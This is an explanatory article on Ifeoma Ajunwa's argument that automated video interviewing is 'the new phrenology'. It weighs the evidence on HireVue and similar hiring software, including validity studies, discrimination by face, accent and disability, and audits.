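# Ifeoma Ajunwa on automated video interviewing as "the new phrenology"

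## What is an automated video interview, and how did Ajunwa come to criticise it?

An automated video interview is a recorded job interview in which software scores the applicant's answers and, in some products, their voice or face. Employers mostly use it early in hiring, to narrow a large pool of applicants to as many as recruiters have time to meet. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, calls it "the new phrenology", after the discredited nineteenth-century practice of reading character and ability from the shape of the skull. She argues that it rests on weak science and gives employers a way to discriminate that looks objective. She has made that case to Congress, in a law journal, in a book, and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law.

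In *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker* (Hendrix, 2023), Ajunwa described an automated video interview as a candidate alone in front of a camera, answering questions that appear as text on the screen, usually with a time limit. Many of the candidates she met while researching her book had no idea that software might grade the recording and assumed that a person would watch it later.

Sometimes that assumption is correct. O'Brien (2021), in *Want a job?*, described how Dana Anthony recorded an interview for a part-time job at Target, was rejected the next day and could not tell who or what had assessed her. Target told O'Brien that its own employees watch the recordings. Atlanta's school district, which used the same interview software, had 50 recruiters scoring recordings by hand.

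"Video interview" and "virtual interview" can mean any of three practices, and people quote statistics about one as if they described another. In a video call, a recruiter and an applicant talk live. In a recorded interview of the kind Target described, the applicant answers alone and a recruiter watches later. In an automated video interview, software scores the recording, and Ajunwa's criticism is about this scoring.

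### How the software arrives at a score

The best-documented system belongs to HireVue, a company in Utah that supplied the software in both of O'Brien's examples. HireVue describes its current method in a guide for corporate buyers. The employer chooses the questions and the applicant records answers. A speech-recognition program transcribes the audio, getting fewer than one English word in ten wrong on average. A language model then converts the transcript into numerical features that represent its meaning. HireVue has used more than 1.5 million interview transcripts to tune 19 versions of this model, one for each "competency" it scores, such as adaptability or problem solving.

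The last step is a regression model, a formula that weights the features and adds them up. It places the answer on a scale from novice to expert, with a description of typical behaviour at each level. HireVue fits the formula to scores that human experts gave to earlier answers, and it adds a penalty during training for score gaps between demographic groups. The employer receives the scores and decides how to use them, including where to set any pass mark. Applicants can opt out, and a recruiter then rates their answers on the same scale.

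HireVue's earlier software analysed facial movements and tone of voice as well as words, according to an October 2019 *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Press Herald. To build a model for a particular job, HireVue had the employer's current workers, from high to low achievers, sit the interview themselves. It then matched their recordings with measures of their performance, such as sales against quota. New applicants scored well if they resembled the workers who had done well, and the software sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Employers could still pursue someone in the bottom tier, but Hilton's head of recruitment said that recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the system ranked highly, so in practice the score worked as a filter.

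Accounts of how much data the old system collected differ widely. HireVue's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, told the *Post* that a 30-minute interview could yield up to 500,000 data points. Ajunwa (2020), in *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa*, repeated a claim of more than a million for each minute of video, while HR Brew took a figure of around 25,000 from her later article. None of these figures deserves much weight, and even a large number of measurements is no evidence that they measure anything useful about a worker.

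### Validity, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

Validity is the degree to which evidence shows that a test measures what it claims to measure or predicts performance in the job. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and set out how employers should check hiring tests, recognise three sorts of evidence for it. Ajunwa, in *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, her 2023 statement to the EEOC, wants all three for every variable in a hiring system:

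- Criterion validity means that scores go together with results on the job. An employer would show, for instance, that applicants with higher interview scores later sold more.
- Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for the job. Someone selling a test of conscientiousness for bookkeepers would need evidence on both points.

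HireVue reports that its current scores correlate at 0.69 with those of expert human raters, across 99,411 interview responses. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so the software's scores account for about half of the variation in the raters' scores. This is decent evidence that the software imitates the raters, but it is relevant to job performance only if the raters' own scores predict performance, which must be shown separately.

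The older method, which trains a model on current staff, has a different problem. It can rely on proxy variables, which are seemingly neutral data that stand in for a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Ajunwa's favourite example comes from a lawyer who audited a hiring system and learned that the two variables it had found most relevant were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Neither is a direct measure of race or sex, but most American Jareds are white men, and the schools that offer lacrosse tend to be affluent and mostly white. The story is second-hand and seems to concern résumés rather than video interviews, but it shows how a model can learn what kind of person already works somewhere without learning what makes them good at the job.

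US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait, as when an employer tells a vendor to mark down every woman. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. Ajunwa and her co-author Daniel Greene found a possible example of disparate impact when they tried to apply for a part-time job at a large retailer. They could not submit the online form without claiming unlimited availability, a condition that excludes people who care for children or relatives, more of whom are women than men. Whether the requirement broke the law would depend on the retailer's reasons for it.

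Federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If 50% of men pass a test and 30% of women do, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Because that is below 80%, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

### HireVue and the face

HireVue began selling automated scoring in 2014 as an add-on to its video software. The scoring system measured facial movements to estimate, for example, how excited an applicant seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers.

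Mondragon told the *Post* that a candidate's face could make up 29% of a score, with words and voice supplying the rest. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* repeated the figure a week later and credited it to him, so it is not independent evidence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. EPIC's *In re HireVue* gives a range of 10% to 30% and attributes it to the company. The two figures are consistent, since HireVue had more than 200 models for different jobs and 29% would be near the top of the range. HireVue's own document called expressions "a very small percentage" of the characteristics it reviewed. That could also be true, because it refers to the number of characteristics, and a few of them can account for a large part of a score.

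HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to Maurer (2021), and announced the change the following January. In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, gave the official reason that software had become much better at analysing language, and non-verbal data added little once a model had the words. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, told O'Brien that the feature had added too little value for the controversy it caused. EPIC (2021) noted that the decision came a year after its complaint.

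Some older HireVue models may have kept the tool for a while. Zuloaga's announcement covered new models, and O'Brien wrote in June 2021 that HireVue had "begun phasing out" the tool.

HireVue's numbers still reflect badly on it. A feature can weigh heavily in a score yet add almost nothing to the prediction, if it is mostly noise or repeats what the applicant's words already show. An applicant could lose a significant part of their score because of how their face moved, even though HireVue itself later found that this information barely improved the predictions employers received.

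### What the products score in 2026

HireVue now says that it uses only the transcript when it scores recorded interviews. The models do not analyse facial expressions, body language, the room behind the applicant, or accent.

That assurance covers one product. In March 2026 HireVue bought the technology of Hireguide, a smaller firm (HireVue, 2026), and in June it launched AI Interviewer, which holds a two-way spoken conversation with each applicant at any hour (HireVue, 2026). It can score the answers and rank the applicants before a recruiter has spoken to any of them. HireVue no longer analyses faces, but AI Interviewer also offers an English proficiency score, for which it evaluates applicants' spoken fluency and pronunciation.

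Other companies sell similar systems. Eightfold AI launched an interviewer in October 2025 to screen large numbers of applicants, and has since added interviews on coding and other job skills. Zoom offers one called BrightHire Screen. Eightfold advertises "skills-based intelligence" and Zoom "more consistent decisions", but neither phrase makes clear exactly what the software measures. Maurer (2026), in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, counts conversational interviewers, which work by chat, voice or video, among the fastest-growing categories of workplace technology. The term "automated video interview" fits them only loosely, since some use no video and the software can respond to what the applicant says. Those that rank people still place a machine-made score between the applicant and a person, which is the step Ajunwa objects to.

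Opinion on automated video interviews is divided. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* suggests that software's consistency across many conversations may help it find the right applicants. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs are avoiding these companies.

### How common is it?

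Ajunwa's figures for the adoption of automated video interviews are unreliable. She told the EEOC that 60% of organisations used video interviews in 2018, and that "the use of automated video interviews sharply increased to 86% in 2020". Her source for the second number is a press release from Gartner, a research firm, and its title refers to organisations conducting *virtual* interviews during the pandemic, which would include ordinary video calls with a manager.

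The 60% figure is no better as a measure of automated scoring. In her House testimony she had presented it, correctly, as the share of surveyed organisations turning to video interviews for recruitment. She also cited a 2011 survey in which 47% of 506 companies already used video interviewing, three years before HireVue sold any automated scoring. Both surveys measured the use of video interviewing. Her list of vendors in the same testimony is similarly loose. It includes Spark Hire, which she describes as helping recruiters screen candidates with on-demand video, without mentioning any software that scores the answers.

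HireVue's figures cover only its own customers, but they show how many used automated scoring. As of 2019, more than 700 companies had used its video software, and a little over 100 employers used the automated assessments. In January 2021 Parker told Kahn that about 20% of customers used the scoring and that the share was rising. So even at the market leader during the pandemic boom, about four in five customers had people judge the recordings.

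There does not seem to be a reliable figure for how widely employers use automated video interviews in 2026. HireVue claims more than 1,150 customers and 80 million video interviews, but these totals do not separate interviews scored by software from those watched by people. Tilo (2026), in *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds*, reports that most human-resources leaders would trust AI to interview applicants, which measures willingness rather than use. It is clearer that use is growing than how common it is. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links the growth to a flood of AI-driven applications from job seekers.

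### Ajunwa's route to the subject

As a doctoral student at Columbia University, Ajunwa interviewed formerly incarcerated people about their return to society. She told Hendrix that these conversations alerted her to how far automated hiring had spread. A system that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment history will reject most people who have served a sentence. When she became a law professor, she decided to study the systems themselves. She and Greene examined 135 archival texts on hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006 and found vendors promising employers that they could "clone your best worker". HireVue's practice of training on current staff was a later version of the same idea.

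Ajunwa first addressed the EEOC in 2016. On 5 February 2020, then at Cornell University, she testified before the House of Representatives' Subcommittee on Civil Rights and Human Services. She called automated video interviewing the newest trend in hiring and the greatest risk to privacy and equal treatment. HireVue dropped facial analysis the following month, though the public did not learn of it for almost a year.

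Ajunwa set out the phrenology comparison in full in *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology* (Ajunwa, 2021), which she finished in July 2021. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published it in an issue devoted largely to the late Joel Reidenberg, a law professor known for "Lex Informatica", the idea that the design of technology sets rules of conduct, so law can act by shaping the design. Her interest in regulating hiring software at the design stage comes from this idea. The issue is dated 2021, but Ajunwa cites the article as 2022.

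By the time Ajunwa wrote the article, the most prominent company scoring faces had publicly stopped doing so. She knew this, but argued that HireVue had already made combining AI with video interviews standard practice in recruitment. She later told Hendrix that many other systems were on the market and that no law prohibited them from analysing faces. In 2023 she repeated the comparison with phrenology to the EEOC, this time asking for a ban. That April, Ajunwa (2023), in *Automated Video Interviews*, a chapter of her book *The Quantified Worker*, described the interviews as one of several ways employers now turn workers into numbers, along with personality tests and workplace wellness programmes.

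## Why does Ajunwa call it "the new phrenology", and does the comparison hold?

Phrenologists believed that each mental faculty has its own organ on the surface of the brain, and that a strong faculty enlarges its organ and raises a bump on the skull. The practice began in Germany and spread across Europe and the United States in the nineteenth century. Practitioners sold thousands of busts marked with the places of traits such as "Conjugality" and "Combativeness", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Facing a Bumpy History*. Many scientists dismissed phrenology even when it was most popular, as UNC Libraries records, and by the end of the century it had lost its scientific standing. The outside of the skull is a poor guide to the brain beneath it, and traits like combativeness have no organ of their own. A phrenologist could also easily read into a skull what he already knew about the person.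 In 1880 A. S. Hamilton examined the death mask of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly and reported overdeveloped regions for combativeness and destructiveness, according to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne. People nevertheless used phrenology to justify racism, sexism and class prejudice.

Some Americans also used phrenology to make decisions about work. *Testing the Truth of Phrenology* (Bittel, 2019) describes believers who consulted practitioners to choose an occupation, as well as clients who tested the claims. Those believers were choosing their own careers, however, whereas an employer screens other people. A closer precedent comes from physiognomy, the older practice of reading character from the face. Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* because the captain, who believed in physiognomy, doubted that a man with Darwin's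 nose had enough energy for the voyage. Language Log quotes the passage in a post about hiring software, *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*.

### Ajunwa's four claims

Ajunwa was not the first to compare hiring software to phrenology. The Outline reported that critics on social media had already accused HireVue of reinventing it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called face scoring "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate" in The Washington Post's *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019).

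Calling a technology "phrenology" can leave it unclear which fault the critic has in mind. Catherine Stinson made this complaint in an essay, reprinted by The Next Web (2021), about software that supposedly identifies criminals by their faces. She thought critics would achieve more by explaining what was wrong with such work than by using "phrenology" as an insult.

Ajunwa does explain, in her article's abstract and in a passage that she quoted to the EEOC. Her argument contains four claims, and each could be right or wrong without the others:

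- The software infers character from outward signs. It assumes that "observable, physical manifestations" reveal the traits of a successful worker.
- The inference lacks scientific support.
- The software learns what success looks like from an employer's existing staff, who are not a random sample and may not be representative.
- The appearance of objectivity makes exclusion look legitimate, as phrenology once did for racist and eugenicist ideas.

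Ajunwa changed her account of the scientific weakness before publication. The abstract of her July 2021 draft cited "shaky or non-proven technological principles", while the published abstract replaces "technological" with "social scientific". The later wording is better because a camera can measure a smile well enough, but inferring a person's character from that smile is doubtful, and a better camera would not fix that.

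### Does the software read character from outward signs?

The comparison holds for the analysis of faces and voices. Ajunwa told Hendrix that HireVue had claimed to judge qualities such as truthfulness and trustworthiness from furrowed brows and tightened lips. Vendors of voice analysis claim to do something similar with pitch, loudness and pace.

The comparison fits words less well. An applicant's answer about how they coped with a sudden change at work may contain evidence of how they cope with change, while a skull contains none. But software can also treat words as mannerisms. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built their own scoring models and found that those for conscientiousness gave higher scores for long answers and words of more than six letters, and lower scores for saying "yes" and "OK". An applicant could do well on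 all of these without describing any conscientious act.

An obvious objection to Ajunwa's comparison is that automated video interviews assess expressions and speech, which are behaviour, whereas phrenologists measured bone. People can change how they speak, and their behaviour sometimes reveals what they are like. Physiognomy seems the closer parallel, since it at least concerns the face. McGill University calls physiognomy and phrenology "conjoined twins" and points out that many leading physiognomists were also phrenologists.

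Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument on physiognomy and extend the term to behaviour. Under their definition, software is physiognomic if it infers or ranks people's character, capabilities or future prospects from "physical or behavioral characteristics". This covers gait and tone of voice, and they cite HireVue as an example. The definition answers the objection about bone, but it is too broad. A computer-marked typing test also infers a capability from behaviour, and nobody thinks it resembles physiognomy. The test differs from a score for brow movements because typing is part of the job.

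Hinkle (2021) compares automated video interviewing to the lie detector, which Congress barred most private employers from using in the 1980s. This is arguably the best of the three comparisons for software that claims to detect feelings, because a polygraph also records real bodily responses, and the problem is what its operator concludes from them.

### Feelings, faces and photographs

Vendors who read emotion from faces rely on the theory of basic emotions, which holds that a few emotions, such as anger and fear, have much the same expression in everyone. *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy* (Grenier and Chartier-Edwards, 2024) identifies this theory as a basis for hiring platforms. In 2019, while HireVue was still scoring faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of the evidence. Stark and Hutson summarise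 it as concluding that nobody can judge emotion from a face alone. One reason is that context affects what people show. Hickman and colleagues, explaining why they avoided software that labels emotions, note that an applicant who feels tense may work hard to look calm.

Ajunwa relies on the same kind of research. She told Hendrix that "the science is not there" and gave the example of a broad American smile, which a Russian might find suspicious. Eleanor Drage co-wrote a 2022 critique of video hiring tools and their promise to remove bias. Downes quotes her telling BBC News that the image analysis had "no scientific basis" and calling it "modern phrenology".

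The review is strong evidence against emotion recognition, but software can analyze a face without identifying emotions. Hickman and colleagues measured 19 small facial movements and head position, and trained models on them without specifying which patterns to look for. On average, these visual cues accounted for 28% of the weight in the models for extraversion and 9% in those for conscientiousness. For the other three traits, words accounted for at least 80% of the weight, leaving at most 20% for face and voice combined. Variation in smiling consistently predicted extraversion. However, the models were predicting how extraverted applicants seemed to people watching the videos, and smiling unsurprisingly affects that impression.

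Photographs are a harder test for Ajunwa's comparison, because a still face is closer to what physiognomists studied. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used a program to estimate the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their photographs. Other researchers had developed the original program from pictures and personality questionnaires that volunteers submitted, and found correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 between its estimates and the questionnaire results.

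Graduates whose photos scored in the top fifth for "desirable" personality had higher estimated first-job pay than those in the bottom fifth, by 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. When Guenzel and colleagues controlled for race, attractiveness, business school, age and features of the picture, the gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7%. The pay figures are a data company's estimates, based on details such as employer, position and location, rather than actual salaries.

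Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* placed the study in a line of discredited attempts to read sexuality and criminality from faces. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025) was favourable, and its author was "impressed". The phrenology label fits one detail of the paper, the composite portraits it reproduces of people who scored low and high on conscientiousness. Stinson's essay traces this technique to Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist who overlaid faces to look for the features of criminals. But a method's origins cannot show that its correlations are false.

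A more serious problem is that the correlations could have several causes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* lists genes, hormones and other people's perceptions of a face among the possible links between face and personality. If employers favour certain faces, those faces will predict pay even if their owners are no better at the work. The study did not try to separate these explanations, so it cannot justify using photographs to choose staff. The researchers seem to have grown more cautious. In their 2025 abstract, they called the measure suitable for wide adoption in hiring, while warning of ethical concerns. In the abstract of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues kept the warning but no longer recommended the measure for hiring.

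### What do interview scores predict?

A modest correlation explains less than it might seem to. At 0.3, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, because 0.3 squared is 0.09. The main results look like this:

| Study | What the software used | What it predicted | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | Words, voice and face | Interviewers' ratings of personality | 0.40 | 16% |
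| Hickman and colleagues | Words, voice and face | Applicants' own ratings of personality | 0.12 | 1% |
| Guenzel and colleagues | A photograph | People's own ratings of personality | 0.14 to 0.36 | 2% to 13% |
| Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* | Words | Trained raters' scores | 0.66 | 44% |
| Liff and colleagues | Words | Performance at work | 0.24 | 6% |

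Hickman and colleagues studied 1,073 mock interviews recorded by students and paid online participants. They trained one set of models to predict how interviewers rated each person's personality and another to predict how people rated themselves. The models predicted the interviewers' ratings fairly well but barely predicted the self-ratings. The interviewers may have been wrong, or the interviewees may not know themselves, but the two groups disagreed. Their ratings of conscientiousness, a trait employers care about, correlated at just 0.09.

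The results also varied greatly by trait. The software's ratings correlated with interviewers' ratings at 0.65 for extraversion, better than a single human rater would be expected to do, but at only 0.27 for emotional stability. Hickman and colleagues also had 99 people do two interviews, and compared one model's scores from the first with the scores that a model trained on a different group gave the second. The correlation was 0.66 for extraversion and 0.05 for emotional stability. An applicant's emotional stability score would therefore depend almost entirely on which model the employer had bought and the day of the interview.

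None of these people were doing a job, so Hickman and colleagues used academic results as a first check on whether the scores predicted anything practical. In one student sample, the scores accounted for 1% to 11% of the variation in grades and admissions-test results, and did not significantly predict college grades.

Liff and colleagues provide the missing evidence linking interview scores to performance at work. The five researchers, four of them HireVue employees, tested the company's transcript-only scores in five organisations. In one, 259 call-centre workers took the interview, and the researchers compared their scores with customer satisfaction ratings. In another, a manufacturer asked applicants for maintenance jobs a question about safety, and after three months supervisors rated those it had hired.

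The average correlation of 0.24 is modest but useful. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the top half for interview scores will also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 by chance. The true correlation may be higher, because the researchers didn't correct for unreliable performance ratings or for organisations having already screened out weaker applicants. It would be good for researchers with no stake in the product to repeat the test.

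This evidence contradicts Stark and Hutson's claim that such systems predict no better than random number generators, at least for transcripts. It does not support scoring faces or voices, which the models did not use. Liff and colleagues left out facial data partly because earlier research had linked non-verbal cues to larger differences between groups, and because applicants dislike having their faces analysed.

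The 15 competencies are also less distinct than they appear in the product. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and communication correlated with the rest at 0.74. The separate scores for composure and problem solving probably both measure, in large part, how well someone answers interview questions.

Research has since covered other traits and tools. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, examine whether the interviews can test cognitive ability. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* evaluates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, general-purpose models that make scoring much cheaper to set up. The risk is that a vendor can now produce a personality score without first collecting evidence about the job.

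### Who decides what success looks like?

Ajunwa's complaint that applicants are compared with existing employees is accurate for HireVue's older method. A company can only measure the performance of people it hired. If its managers spent years rejecting good candidates of a certain kind, its data will contain few examples of how such candidates perform.

The complaint applies less well to newer products. HireVue now trains its models on experts' ratings of real applicants from many employers. Psychologists at myInterview, another vendor, watched more than 30,000 interviews for signs of the Big Five traits, according to HR Brew's *One-way video interviews are impersonal, candidates say, and raise privacy concerns*. In both cases the software is modelled on the judgement of a small group of raters instead of on a workforce.

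Those raters can be unrepresentative too. Liff and colleagues employed 30, of whom 47% were white, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic, with none counted as Black. The researchers trained the raters carefully, gave them written examples of good and bad answers, and had at least two people score each response. Judging applicants by these ratings is much better than judging them by their resemblance to the current sales team, but a few dozen people still set the standard for every applicant.

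This part of Ajunwa's argument is about eugenics and its picture of an ideal human being. In Reimagining the Internet's *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, she described a continuous line from eugenics to the search for an "ideal worker". This argument has little to do with phrenology as a theory of the skull, and it would apply equally to software that read only exam results.

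### Are human interviewers any better?

Vendors reasonably reply that people judge by appearances too. HireVue told HR Brew that its assessments reduce bias and draw on more than a century of research in organisational psychology. Loren Larsen, its chief technology officer in 2019, dismissed critics such as Whittaker as uninformed about how psychologists study workers. Independent researchers make a milder case. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* presents Hickman's research as evidence that software could make hiring more objective.

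Human interviewers are inconsistent. Liff and colleagues cite research in which agreement was 0.74 between interviewers on the same panel but only 0.44 between those who held separate interviews. In other research they cite, when people repeated an interview a year later, their two scores correlated at no more than 0.30. Scores from HireVue's software correlated at 0.72 between two interviews, but the average gap was only about six weeks, so the comparison favors the software.

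Consistency is an advantage of automated scores, and rejecting them in favour of a distracted recruiter would not obviously help applicants. But a consistent formula can still be unfair, because it applies a bad rule to everyone, and an applicant who fails with one employer may fail in the same way with every employer that uses the product. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa disputes the assumption that removing people from a decision removes their bias. The bias can enter earlier, through the people who choose the data and define a good answer.

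Kahn worried that the software could put a "pseudoscientific veneer" over an already arbitrary process. This seems the most persuasive part of the phrenology comparison, because a score is harder for a rejected applicant to challenge than a recruiter's dislike of their manner. The history of phrenology also suggests that scientific criticism alone may not remove the software's apparent authority, since people used phrenology to defend prejudice while many scientists were dismissing it.

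### Would better validity answer Ajunwa?

If a vendor produced a face score that correlated at 0.5 with job performance, the claim that the inference lacks scientific support would fail, but Ajunwa could keep most of her argument. Employers would still be using the score to infer character from outward signs, and it might still favour candidates who resemble the people employers already prefer.

Guenzel and colleagues report that their photo scores predict labour-market outcomes about as well as race does. The comparison inadvertently illustrates why predictive power alone does not justify a hiring method, since race predicts pay partly because of discrimination, and that does not justify hiring by race. In a report on hiring algorithms, Upturn (2018) similarly urged debate over whether a correlation should count as proof of validity under discrimination law.

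Ajunwa's own standard is more demanding, because it requires every variable to have criterion, content and construct validity. A test that met it would answer much more of her case than one that showed only a correlation. The safety question for maintenance workers comes fairly close to meeting it, because following safety rules is part of the job. It is hard to see how a score for lip movements could ever do so.

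Ajunwa told the EEOC that automated video interviewing has "no probative value for hiring". That is still a fair description of the evidence for scores based on faces or inferred emotions. The claim goes too far for scores based on transcripts, because HireVue's scores explain some of the difference between good and bad workers, though only about 6%.

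## How could scoring faces, voices and words discriminate by race, accent or disability?

A score can predict performance on average and still treat some groups worse. The software may measure those groups less accurately, or it may compare everyone with a standard that suits the employer's current employees. Ajunwa told the EEOC that interviews scored by speech software create an opportunity for accent discrimination, and that software claiming to detect emotion also discriminates by race and gender.

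### Faces and expressions

Software that learns from examples tends to do worst on the kinds of people who are rare in those examples. Ajunwa cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

This is only indirect evidence about interviews, since interview software doesn't need to guess anyone's sex, but it shows that a program can look accurate overall while performing badly for one group. If software has trouble locating the mouth or eyebrows on a dark-skinned face, its errors will carry over into any score based on their movements.

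Ajunwa's other main source, Lauren Rhue (2018), ran photographs of professional basketball players through two emotion recognition programs. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling just as much. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black applicant assessed by such a program might have to smile more than a white applicant to get the same result.

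Ajunwa cites both studies for a slightly different claim, that cultures and genders differ in how they express emotion. Rhue's study is about software that reads similar expressions differently, and a vendor might reduce that problem by training on more Black faces. Cultural differences are harder to correct for. A program could measure a Russian applicant's brief smile perfectly and still wrongly rate the applicant as unfriendly. To avoid that error, it would need data on where each applicant came from, and scoring people differently by national origin would create another legal problem.

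Neither study tested an interview product, but both are good reasons to distrust one that scores faces.

### Accents and the transcript

Scoring only transcripts does not necessarily remove the effect of accent. If the speech-recognition program mistranscribes an applicant's answer, the scoring model receives words the applicant never said, and it may also receive fewer words. Hickman and colleagues' models gave longer answers higher scores for conscientiousness, so in a similar system an applicant could lose marks because the program dropped part of a sentence.

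HireVue's error rate of less than one English word in ten is an average, which can hide large differences between applicants. Suppose the program gets 8% of words wrong for nine-tenths of applicants and 25% wrong for the rest. The overall rate would be 9.7%, still less than one word in ten.

General-purpose speech recognition has well-documented gaps of this kind. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested programs from five large technology companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those programs are now old, but Koenecke does not think the problem will disappear as companies gather more recordings. She told Axios (*AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025) that developers also need new model designs and continual testing across accents and dialects.

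Tech Policy Press' *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* extends the concern to people whose first language is not English and people with speech disabilities. It also calls for much more research on specific hiring products. The lack of such research is the main gap in the evidence, because a transcription error matters only if it changes the score, and some will not.

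Ajunwa does cite one source about a specific product, an audit of HireVue. In her article on phrenology, she wrote that the audit suggested that accent discrimination "may already be present in the company's assessment outcomes". O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, conducted the audit. ORCAA's published summary, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career and campus hires.

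Her reading goes too far. According to Kahn, the audit was mostly favorable to HireVue and suggested that the company investigate possible accent bias, which doesn't show that the auditor found any. Kahn also reported that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which were hard for the system to score. This difference arguably supports Ajunwa's general concern better than the remark about accents does.

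HireVue, too, overstated what the audit showed. HireVue (2021) announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", quoting ORCAA, but the auditors had examined only one use case, which the company considered representative. Low (2021) reposted an article by a critic who had seen the audit and thought HireVue's partial quotation misleading. The audit appears neither to have established accent discrimination nor to have cleared HireVue's whole range of products.

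Accent can affect the score more directly in HireVue's newer AI Interviewer, which offers to evaluate applicants' pronunciation. An employer might justify this for a telephone job, but for work that involves little speaking it could penalise people just for having an accent.

### Copying the existing workforce

Even software that transcribes every word correctly can discriminate by learning from an employer's past choices. Ajunwa gives the example of Amazon, whose engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models that used about 50,000 terms from past résumés to pick out promising candidates. Within a year they noticed that the system favored men, probably because most of the résumés it had learned from were men's. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges.

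An interview model trained on current employees can learn in the same way as Amazon's system, which read résumés. Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes software that compares applicants with current employees using only transcripts, so it could reward the way those employees talk.

However, the best recent experiment on race and gender found that transcript scoring favoured the groups Ajunwa worries about. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A leading interview platform scored the transcripts of 1,019 people who completed a recorded interview, and professional recruiters scored the same interviews using the same criteria. On average, women and under-represented minorities (mostly Black or Hispanic people) scored about a fifth of a standard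 deviation higher with the software than with the recruiters.

The shortlists differed more. Minority applicants made up 32% of the sample, 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the software's. Men made up 59% of the sample, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the software's, so they reached the software's top tenth at about half the rate of women, well below the four-fifths threshold. These figures combine three jobs and so do not show adverse impact in any one of them, but an employer could not assume that using the software had eliminated discrimination.

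It is hard to tell whether the software or the recruiters scored applicants more fairly. The software's scores better predicted which applicants would have a new job or role a year later, but they accounted for only 2% of the variation, and other employers' prejudices could affect who gets hired. The recruiters saw or heard the applicants, while the software used only transcripts. If the recruiters were reacting to faces and voices, the result supports Ajunwa's objection to scoring those and weakens the case against scoring transcripts. Avery and colleagues compared scores by race and gender, so the questions about accent and disability remain open.

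The experiment also found that many applicants dropped out before they could be scored. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, although women and men were equally likely to continue when there was no interview. An audit limited to scored applicants would omit the women who left before scoring.

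### Disability

Ajunwa discusses disability only briefly, in a 2023 article for *WIRED*, but other writers have developed the point. Brookings argued in 2019 that the data used to train interview software may contain too few relevant examples of disabled people, and noted that speech recognition works poorly for some of them, including people with a deaf accent. Collecting more data would help less with disability than with race because disabilities vary so much. For example, recordings of deaf speakers would do little to help a program assess someone with facial paralysis.

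In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, 11 in focus groups and eight in individual interviews. Nine of the 19 had direct experience of AI interviews. All of them viewed the technology negatively, though a few liked being able to interview at home at a time that suited them.

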